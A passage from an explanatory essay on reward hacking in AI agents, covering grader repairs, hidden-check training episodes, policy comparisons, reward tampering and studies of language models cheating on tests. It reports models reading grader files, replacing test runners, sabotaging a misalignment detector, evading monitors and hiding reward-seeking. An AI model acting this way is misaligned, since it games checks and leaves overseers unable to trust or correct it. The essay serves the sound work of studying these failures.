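But the members of each ensemble still shared some flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. The members had learned from the same comparisons and made the same mistakes on text unlike that training data, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

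Removing one flaw can also lead a model to exploit another more. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. The length penalty caused these problems, since confidence and accuracy did not change without it.

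Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the data. The optimized policy produces a different mix of responses, and its behavior depends on reward model scores that may not be recoverable from the fixed data. Comparing rankings isn't enough either, because two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies if their score differences vary in size. They also prove that evaluators can identify a successful repair by examining policies optimized before and after it and tracking several biases as well as true quality. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed reported enough evidence of this kind.

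Some repair methods now search for a reward model's flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for responses that expose a reward model's errors and adds them to its training data. The resulting models were harder to hack and produced better policies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices and tests them with counterfactual edits. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs of responses, and training data aimed at those biases made three reward models more robust on *HARVE*'s benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs. Both methods reduce the need to guess the flaws in advance, but a policy trained against the repaired model may still find others.

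### A repaired grader for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's grader is a reward model that reads the program, the visible test results and the agent's note about its work. It gives too much credit to notes that claim thorough testing, and it misses hard-coded answers. Training it on comparisons where the losing solution is borrowed from another task would reduce the credit it gives such notes, because losing solutions would now contain the same claim. This wouldn't fix the hard-coding problem, because a program that hard-codes three dates is still a response to the calendar task and would win against any program borrowed from another task.

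Crome-style edits fit this problem better. A designer could take a working program, replace its general rule with the three memorized values, and leave the note unchanged. The visible tests would still pass, and the reward model would have to learn to prefer the original. The designer could run both programs on other months to confirm that the edited one fails, which is much easier than confirming that an edited essay got worse.

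In the 1,000 ordinary episodes from earlier, the grader approved 8 broken programs and rejected 2 working ones. Suppose the repaired grader approves 1 broken program and rejects no working ones. Approval and the intended outcome then agree in 99.9% of episodes instead of 99%. This is a real improvement, since cheating is now rewarded in one episode instead of eight, and an agent that had begun to hard-code answers out of habit would rarely be rewarded for it.

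But any improvement to the grader gives the agent even less evidence about whether to aim for the grader's approval or for a working program. An agent that aims for a working program and one that aims for approval earn the same reward in 999 of 1,000 episodes, and the one that aims for approval earns more in the remaining episode. The approval-seeking agent may still hard-code answers when it expects a weaker grader.

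The repaired model could be more useful as the trusted check in decorrelated episodes. Designers could show the agent the old grader's verdict but base the reward on the repaired model's, so that impressing the old grader with a false note would earn nothing. However, the repaired model would have to lack the flaws that the agent could exploit in the old grader. If both were trained on the same comparisons, they might share many flaws, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did, and the agent would still earn reward for exploiting the shared ones.

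## What decorrelated episodes can and cannot select against

If a repaired reward model sets the reward in decorrelated episodes, an agent that can spot those episodes can easily earn more by satisfying the repaired model there and the old grader in ordinary episodes. Classifiers can do something similar when they recognize edited reviews or memorize rare exceptions. Enough varied counterexamples eventually make a classifier's shortcut useless, but they don't make it useless for an agent to pursue reward.

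### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

In the pneumonia example, the hospital leaves traces in the X-ray and the label is not part of the input, so researchers can vary the hospital while keeping the labels correct. Visible tests are like the hospital because the agent can see them and the designers can make their results differ from the reward. To train the agent not to pursue reward itself, the designers would need episodes in which an agent that correctly works out what earns reward, and does it, earns less than one that does something else. No such episode can exist, because whatever the designers choose to reinforce becomes the reward, R, in the update rule.

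The agent doesn't observe the reward in advance, so it has to infer what the reward depends on. A classifier could in principle infer what its labels depend on, too. If one annotator is careless and the classifier can identify which examples that annotator labeled, copying the annotator's mistakes lowers its loss. This is probably a minor problem for classifiers of X-rays. It could be a larger one for a language model that was trained on text about graders and can sometimes open the grader's files.

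### Three policies

Suppose 5% of the coding agent's training episodes are decorrelated. In each of these, a visible test has the wrong expected value, and a hidden check gives reward only if the program works. In the other 95%, the visible tests determine the reward. They are usually right, but in 3% of these ordinary episodes they contain a wrong expected value, so the agent gets reward only for a wrong result.

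Compare three policies, each skilled enough to produce whatever result it aims for:

- The outcome-seeker always writes a working program.
- The test-follower always makes the visible tests pass.
- The reward-seeker works out what the reward depends on and delivers that. It recognizes 80% of the decorrelated episodes and treats the rest as ordinary.

| Policy | Ordinary, tests right (92.15% of episodes) | Ordinary, tests wrong (2.85%) | Decorrelated (5%) | Average reward |
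|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9715 |
| Test-follower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Reward-seeker | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Without decorrelated episodes, the test-follower would earn 1 and the outcome-seeker 0.97. Adding these episodes puts the outcome-seeker ahead of the test-follower by 0.0215, as the designers wanted. But the reward-seeker is ahead of the outcome-seeker by 0.0185, so training favors reward-seeking over outcome-seeking almost as strongly as it favors outcome-seeking over test-following.

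False alarms also reduce the reward-seeker's reward only slightly. If it wrongly detects a hidden check in a fifth of ordinary episodes, it writes a working program in those episodes and loses reward only when the tests are wrong. Its average reward falls from 0.99 to 0.984.

### When the outcome-seeker catches up

Let *d* be the share of episodes that are decorrelated, *e* the share of ordinary episodes in which the tests pay only for a wrong result, and *q* the share of decorrelated episodes that the reward-seeker recognizes. The average rewards are

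outcome-seeker: 1 − (1 − d)e

test-follower: 1 − d

reward-seeker: 1 − d(1 − q)

The outcome-seeker earns at least as much as the reward-seeker when

d(1 − q) ≥ (1 − d)e

The decorrelated episodes that the reward-seeker misses must be at least as common as the ordinary episodes with wrong tests. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Outcome-seeker | Test-follower | Reward-seeker |
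|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9715 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2% of episodes decorrelated | 0.9706 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 15% of episodes decorrelated | 0.9745 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Tests wrong in 1% of ordinary episodes | 0.9905 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reward-seeker recognizes 40% | 0.9715 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reward-seeker recognizes all | 0.9715 | 0.95 | 1 |

When only 2% of episodes are decorrelated, even the test-follower earns more reward than the outcome-seeker. The outcome-seeker catches up with the reward-seeker if designers raise the decorrelated share to about 13%, cut the tests' error rate to about 1%, or disguise the decorrelated episodes well enough that the reward-seeker recognizes at most 43% of them.

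Adding decorrelated episodes works poorly against an agent that is better at recognizing them. If the reward-seeker recognizes 95% of them, the required share of decorrelated episodes rises from 13% to 37.5%, and at 99% it rises to 75%. Fixing the ordinary tests so that they never reward a wrong result works better, because the outcome-seeker then gets a reward of 1 no matter how many decorrelated episodes the reward-seeker recognizes.

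Even so, the example makes the reward-seeker a little too easy to beat. Suppose it recognizes 40% of decorrelated episodes and meets a test that contradicts the task description, with no sign of a hidden check. These cases are either decorrelated episodes it failed to recognize (3% of all episodes) or ordinary episodes with wrong tests (2.85%), so a working program is slightly more likely to earn the reward. A reward-seeker that learned this would write a working program in every such conflict and earn 0.9715, the same as the outcome-seeker. An agent that makes the best use of its clues can never do worse on average than one that follows a fixed rule, because following the rule is one of its options. Decorrelated episodes can therefore select against a reward-seeker only if it uses its clues imperfectly.

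*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that a tie in training can still lead to very different behavior later. If a user asks for the calendar function and no tests are visible, the outcome-seeker still handles leap years, while the reward-seeker's behavior depends on whether it thinks anyone will check.

### No reward for ignoring reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives an early version of this argument. Suppose designers send an agent a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". An agent that concludes this has a reason to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

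*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the point to language models. Adding training inputs on which the proxy and the true objective diverge may fail to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates what the grader rewards also earns high reward on the new inputs, so training doesn't penalize it for seeking reward.

This all depends on whether models can anticipate the grader correctly, which *q* represents in the example. The paper collects some evidence that they try. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for the grader's files and read them in up to a third of samples on tests built to elicit reward-seeking. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 represents easy-to-hack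 environments differently from hard-to-hack ones. None of these results measures how often a model would spot a planted fault, though the last suggests that models pick up roughly the right kind of clues.

Training against bad behavior may also teach a reward-seeker only what graders reward in that setting. The paper cites earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

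### Which motivations training strengthens

Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research developed the behavioral selection model, in which the three-policy comparison is one case of a general rule. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens the computations inside a model that produce the behavior training selects for. To predict how a motivation will fare, one draws a causal diagram from the agent's actions through the grader to the reward, and then to influence over how the deployed model behaves. A motivation does well if pursuing it raises that influence.

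The post's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent motivated to pass the correct tests does fairly well. It would earn more if it also passed the erroneous ones and flattered the reward model, so the intended motivation isn't the one that training favors most. Three other kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something close to it in the diagram, such as being deployed.
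- Schemers have some long-term goal and pursue reward because it keeps them in a position to achieve that goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, perhaps none of them about reward, that together produce the most rewarded behavior.

Kludges complicate the invented example. The agent described earlier, for instance, makes the tests pass except where an expected value is plainly wrong. If that exception covers 80% of the decorrelated episodes and none of the ordinary ones, the agent earns 0.99 without any idea of what determines its reward. Designers therefore can't tell from the reward whether they have trained a reward-seeker or an agent with one exception. The difference matters because the agent with the exception is unlikely to invent new ways of pleasing a grader it has never encountered.

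Mallen gives a reason to expect training to select against kludges. In a new kind of environment, a kludge has no drive that fits, whereas an agent that knows what would be rewarded can act on that knowledge immediately. Training then strengthens this more general motivation. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough.

Variety among decorrelated episodes is therefore both useful and risky. Many kinds of planted fault make it hard to succeed with a list of exceptions, which helps any agent with a general aim, whether that aim is to write a working program or to do whatever is rewarded. According to a secondhand report, models trained on diverse graders learned to reason about the grader, which would fit the second possibility.

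### Selecting against the reward-seekers that show

Developers could try to find reward-seekers and train the tendency away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that this may replace an obvious problem with a hidden one. A pure reward-seeker cares about the current episode, so it will take a large reward for openly bad behavior even if developers then retrain it. An influence-seeker, which wants to keep shaping what the deployed model does, would give up the reward and avoid notice. (Experiments that make such offers, called honest tests, come up later.)

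Suppose developers have 100 candidate models: 60 outcome-seekers, 30 open reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers. A test catches 27 of the open reward-seekers and nothing else. Discarding those 27 raises the share of outcome-seekers from 60% to 82%. But influence-seekers now make up 10 of the 13 remaining problem models, up from 10 of 40, and running the test again won't catch them.

Training against the test is riskier than discarding models that fail it, because a reward-seeker can pass by learning to disbelieve the offer without changing what it pursues. Redwood Research describes how developers in a race whose training keeps producing misaligned models must choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

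Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that fitness-seekers probably adapt to a new reward after very few examples, because they only have to update their beliefs about what is rewarded. This helps developers who want to redirect a model, but it also makes quick progress on decorrelated episodes hard to interpret. If the coding agent stops following faulty tests after 50 such episodes, it may have learned either to aim for working programs or to expect hidden checks.

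The same essay predicts that fitness-seekers will work well only where someone might check, and calls the result "Potemkin work". Such a coding agent would handle February 1900 correctly if it suspected a hidden test for that date, but might be careless about a security flaw that no grader would notice. The essay describes its analysis as speculative, and the categories are idealized, since real models probably have mixed motivations.

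### Why training may not produce a reward-seeker

The structural argument identifies a policy that training can't penalize, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents don't generally pursue reward.

Turner argues that an update strengthens computations the network is already running and does not create thoughts about reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin. Its network is processing trash, bins and arm movements while it works, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". Turner also argues that an agent selected for high reward need not pursue reward, because the same selection equally favors agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash in the bin. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but few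 of them can be said to aim at it.

Turner's claim is about agents that value the reward signal for its own sake. A coding agent that hard-codes expected values or tries to please whoever is judging needn't value reward in that way, so the claim doesn't rule out reward-seeking in the broader sense used here. Language models, unlike the robot, are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since conceded that training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has, but still predicts that standard training won't by itself produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task.

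How strongly training optimizes also matters. Suppose the agent picks one of the three policies at the start of each episode, and training reweights them by the formula given earlier for sycophancy, with each policy's average reward as its score. With an optimization strength β of 5, the odds of reward-seeking over outcome-seeking rise by only about 10%. If the pretrained model was 100 times as likely to pick outcome-seeking, β would have to reach about 250 before the two were equally likely. Real training doesn't choose among finished policies, so these figures are only illustrative, but a gap of 0.0185 in average reward clearly has little effect unless optimization is strong. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the first dangerously capable systems will probably be far from optimal, and that researchers should therefore study what models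 are inclined to do before selection acts on them.

It is less clear whether simplicity favors the reward-seeker or the outcome-seeker. If it is difficult to tell which grader sets the reward, a reward-seeker has to keep track of graders, clues and probabilities, while an outcome-seeker only has to understand the task, which both must do anyway. A penalty on long reasoning could decide the matter, since the reward-seeker loses its whole advantage if the penalty for reasoning about the grader is 0.0185 per episode. On the other hand, "do what gets rewarded" is one rule for every task, while "do what the designers want" has to be interpreted anew for each. Arguments that simply count the possible motivations don't settle this either. Another commenter objects that they are invalid unless they account for which motivations neural networks tend to learn.

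An outcome-seeker can also go wrong without starting to care about reward. In the 2.85% of episodes where the tests reward only a wrong result, training pushes it to do something other than write a working program. Redwood Research describes a model that still sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want that behavior. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is allowed, aims to remove the conflict between instructions and reward.

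In a later clarification, Mallen concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection (what a model concludes when it thinks about its own aims), and that reflection may be the main influence on AI motivations. If so, comparing average rewards would be less informative about advanced systems than about present ones.

Given these replies, reward-seeking is not inevitable, but decorrelated episodes still cannot penalize it. Designers would probably benefit most from fixing ordinary tests that reward wrong results, because every such test gives reward-seeking an advantage. The next priority is disguising the decorrelated episodes, which will get harder as models improve.

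### Separating an action from its own feedback

So far the reward-seeker has only predicted what determines its reward, but an agent might also change what determines it, for example by editing the test file. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering and distinguish it from exploiting flaws in a reward process that the agent leaves alone. Their rule for preventing it uses a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something in order to get reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. If the designers remove the path, the agent no longer has that reason, however capable it is.

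Decoupled approval applies a similar idea to the training update. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have a supervisor rate individual actions by their overall consequences, and change the usual procedure as follows:

1. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other.
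3. The supervisor's rating changes the probability of the action the agent asked about, not of the one it carried out.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the rating the agent receives, and the agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favors working by the correct margin of 1.

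The proof generalizes this. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) its true rating, and *c* the corruption caused by the other action. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)]

The right side splits *c* from *k* because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. So only the true ratings affect the average update, even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

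Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, and the agent can push the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
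|---|---|---|
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action carried out, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

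The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent trained on rewards it couldn't alter, and that agent presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. But most of the improvement came before decoupling, when rating single actions cut tampering from 78% to 18% because the agent no longer gained from setting up later chances to tamper. The supervisor was also close to ideal, since its ratings came from a network trained on the true reward.

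Training against the detector is a small example of selecting against visible misbehavior. The detector detected every tampering episode from a previously unseen agent. When Uesato and colleagues built it into the reward, a new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

For the coding agent, a decoupled version might draw two possible commands, run one and ask a reviewer about the other. A command that makes the review system approve everything would then raise the ratings of all commands equally, so training would not favor it. But if the reviewer mistakes a hard-coded function for a real solution, training still reinforces the hard-coding, because the error is in the reviewer's judgment, not in corrupted feedback. Decoupled approval guarantees that training favors what the reviewer really approves of. An agent that aims to predict that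 approval does as well as one that wants working programs, so decoupled approval does not affect the structural argument.

The guarantee also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. A command that leaves the reviewer a note praising that command would violate this assumption, because the note raises one rating more than the others. The reviewer must also judge the long-term effects of commands that nobody runs, which would be hard in a coding task with hundreds of steps. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that never gained from tampering in training might still tamper in situations that training did not cover.

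## What happened when language models were trained where cheating and success differ

No published experiment appears to have trained a large language model on a mixture of ordinary and decorrelated episodes and then checked what the model had learned to pursue. In the closest studies, researchers rewarded models for cheating, stopped rewarding them for it, or changed the instructions so that cheating was allowed. Most used programming tasks much like the coding agent's.

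### What models learn when cheating pays

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether models that learn to flatter users go on to tamper with their own reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the earlier study used a carefully designed series of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases.

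*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, later reported much broader effects. Researchers taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where it learned to hack. According to the blogger thezvi's summary, *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model began to misbehave in other ways when it learned to hack. It considered malicious goals and cooperated with bad actors. When the researchers had it work on the study's own code, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to many others emergent misalignment.

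Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the later safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Deleting the examples of hacking from the training data did not help. When hacks worked only about half the time, the broader misbehavior was roughly half as severe.

That last result suggests that even some honest episodes help. But it comes from closing loopholes, while a decorrelated episode leaves them open and still rewards the honest solution.

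Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment for the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), using four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their programming environment had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. For comparison, they trained the same models with the loopholes closed.

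The models usually learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. Among models that learned about the hacks from documents, the average rate of misaligned behavior ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this behavior came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one 7-billion-parameter model did 65% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model trained without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking may not explain the whole increase. Golechha and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model seemed to make the written reasoning less honest, because the model worked through the problem as if to solve it and then hacked.

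They suspected that three loopholes were too few, and that a wide variety might cause more misalignment by teaching a model to seek reward in general. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, then trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more diverse set of environments without telling them about any hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and at one point it replaced the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. Contrary to the suspicion, both models scored about zero on nearly every test of broader misalignment. The exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

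The cheating carried over to some new tasks, but the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. That seems closer to the kludges in the behavioral selection model than to a general reward-seeker, so it is weak evidence that varied graders don't automatically produce reward-seeking. The evidence is weak because nearly all the environments involved software, and Yudelson and Ivanov say they may not have trained for long enough.

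### Taking the reward away from cheating

*Steering RL Training*, a forum post from December 2025, comes closer to decorrelated episodes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). A loophole allowed the model to replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

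Before training, the model did this in 0.09% of attempts. In every training run with the loophole open and no countermeasures, it discovered the trick within about the first 100 of 200 steps. After training, it cheated in 79% of evaluation attempts, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained with the loophole closed almost never cheated.

The researchers then left the loophole open and tried two ways of dealing with attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating. A penalty subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earned, while screening removed the attempt from the training update. When the monitor had access to the results of the full tests, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than those trained with the loophole closed.

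With the penalty and a perfect monitor, cheating earns nothing and a working program earns full reward, as would happen in a decorrelated episode with an editable test file. But every training episode followed the same rule, so the model never had to choose between a grader that could be fooled and one that couldn't. The evaluation also used the same loophole, with different function names. The experiment shows that a trusted reward can stop a model from adopting a particular cheat, but not what the model would do about other cheats.

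Screening did slightly worse because it left in attempts that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Those attempts kept earning reward, so replacing tests became more common. The coding agent's designers could have the same problem if the hidden check tests only whether the program works. An agent that writes a correct function and also disables the visible tests would still get full reward.

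Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, models trained with the penalty cheated in 15% of attempts on average, because cheating rose sharply in one run. Penalties based on a classifier that used the model's activations kept cheating at 0%, even though the classifier was only 80% accurate during training. A language model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. Models learned less about programming when the monitor was less accurate.

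Penalties can fail because they are too small. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating attempts and 10% of all others, and the penalty equals the reward of 1 for passing. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average and an honest failure earns −0.1, so the model does better by cheating on a problem it can't solve. The penalty would have to exceed 1.25 to reverse this. The model may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating rose sharply, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, the responses grew unusually long, which made them harder for the judge to assess.

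*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds environments in which the same model can earn reward by flattering medical patients or by exploiting the grading of biographies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* leaves the reward unchanged and instead penalizes the model for changing its word-by-word predictions of the prompt, while leaving its response free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating in up to 100% of attempts, this penalty kept the rate under 3% without reducing accuracy. If the result holds more widely, the method could help where designers have no trusted check.

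A trusted check can also be accurate but provide little learning signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact reward with several flawed ones on a task where a model has to cite the features behind a decision. Training on the exact reward, which graded the explanation itself, raised the score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 steps. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to produce the decision, and a model trained against it cited eight features when three were enough. A reward for the final outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the score fell to 0.714.

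Designers also can't find the cases they need just by looking through ordinary training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when the records contain no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts, no monitor can use them to tell which rewarded answers are right, even if they include all of the model's probabilities and updates.

### When the model never tries the honest route

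In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) show what happens when training follows the flawed grader throughout. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, into text for language models. In some of these environments, the agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles, so it can step back and forth over them instead of completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward.

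The untrained Qwen2.5 models did badly on both rewards. The table gives approximate results after reinforcement learning on the observed reward.

| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | 0 |

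Çağatan and Zhao could not fix this by giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history or rewarding more random behavior.

The Boat Race result is partly due to the models not exploring enough. They never tried completing laps, which would have earned an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what they got by stepping back and forth. Training them on the hidden reward instead wouldn't necessarily have helped, just as extra weight doesn't help a coding agent that always satisfies the faulty test.

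Good scores can also be accidental. In a world that tests whether agents resist being switched off, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward without any training. In its reasoning, it misidentified the off-switch tile as something to collect, and it walked into the tile.

### Correct answers and the reasoning behind them

Suppose the designers solve all these problems and reward only honest solutions. The model's reasoning can still spoil the result, as *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* demonstrated in 2025. The experiment used coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, much like the faulty February test, and had three steps:

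1. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for incorrect ones. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions, and checked by hand that none wrote special cases for the tests. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned the model on these examples, including the reasoning.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before. When the researchers kept the instruction during fine-tuning, it cheated less.

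The reasoning probably explains the difference. The model's reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one, the model considered adding special cases for incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct logic first. With the instruction removed, training on these examples taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked.

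The correct answers still had some effect, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after the same training. But every model cheated more than it did when the instruction stayed in. A commenter pointed out that the experiment can't show whether training reinforced the written reasoning or the hidden computations that produced the answer. Fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning would help settle this, and the researchers agreed it was worth doing.

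The version that kept the instruction is probably the closest match to a decorrelated episode in any of these studies. The prompt pushed the model toward passing the visible tests, one test was wrong, and training favored the correct program. Cheating fell, but the training was supervised fine-tuning on 146 examples, and the evaluation problems came from the same collection as those examples.

The result is also relevant to reward-seeking. If the coding agent writes a correct function because it suspects a hidden check, training may reinforce that reasoning as well as the correct code.

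### Asking for the cheating

The coding agent's designers can't give every episode a trusted check. In episodes without one, they could change the instruction to fit the reward. This method, called inoculation prompting, involves requesting the unwanted behavior during training and dropping the request afterwards. For example, if the training data contain programs that hard-code the expected values, the designers would write a prompt that tells the model to hard-code them.

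In a simplified case where the model either hard-codes or doesn't, training on a hard-coded program pushes the model toward hard-coding with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gives to hard-coding. The push is 0.98 if *p* is 2% with the ordinary prompt, but only 0.30 if an explicit request to hard-code raises *p* to 70%. What the model learns may also depend partly on the request being present.

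*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In one, every solution in the training data hard-coded its answer to a visible test. Qwen 2 7B learned to cheat when trained on these solutions with ordinary prompts. When trained with either of two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training, apparently because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

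Another setting used a spurious correlation: restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data but lower ones in the test data. During training, Wichers and colleagues instructed the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse, so designers have to know what the spurious feature is.

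Small changes in wording also mattered. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In three of the settings, and with a second model on the coding task, the prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the simple calculation. But the prompts protected the Qwen model even though none of them made it cheat before training, so the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

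Results in reinforcement learning are less consistent. In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation removed most of the broader misalignment even though the model still learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues tried six variations of the prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to hack with all of them. Misalignment on two tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. *Steering RL Training* measured the cheating itself and found that inoculation gave modest protection against it, which varied a lot between runs. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance most.

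Yudelson and Ivanov told an already trained model that hacking was evil but kept rewarding it for hacking. Its hacking dropped briefly and then recovered. The model showed no broader misalignment and never mentioned the warning in its reasoning.

Designers could combine inoculation with decorrelated episodes. They could tell the agent that only the visible tests count in episodes where that is true, and give ordinary instructions in episodes where a trusted check sets the reward. Training would then pair ordinary instructions with honest work, which is what users want. But the agent might just as easily learn to treat the instructions as a clue to who is grading. No published experiment seems to have tested the combination.

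### Good behavior only in familiar episodes

Inoculated models keep some of what they learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes models trained to write insecure code while instructed to be a malicious assistant. They behaved well with no system prompt, but telling them "You are evil" made them broadly misaligned again. Even telling them that they wrote secure code had some of this effect.

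Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts can do this too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without a system prompt, models trained without the instruction gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of those trained with it almost never did. When given the instruction again, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters." A coding agent trained under "only the visible tests count" might likewise start cheating when a user innocently writes that all the tests must pass.

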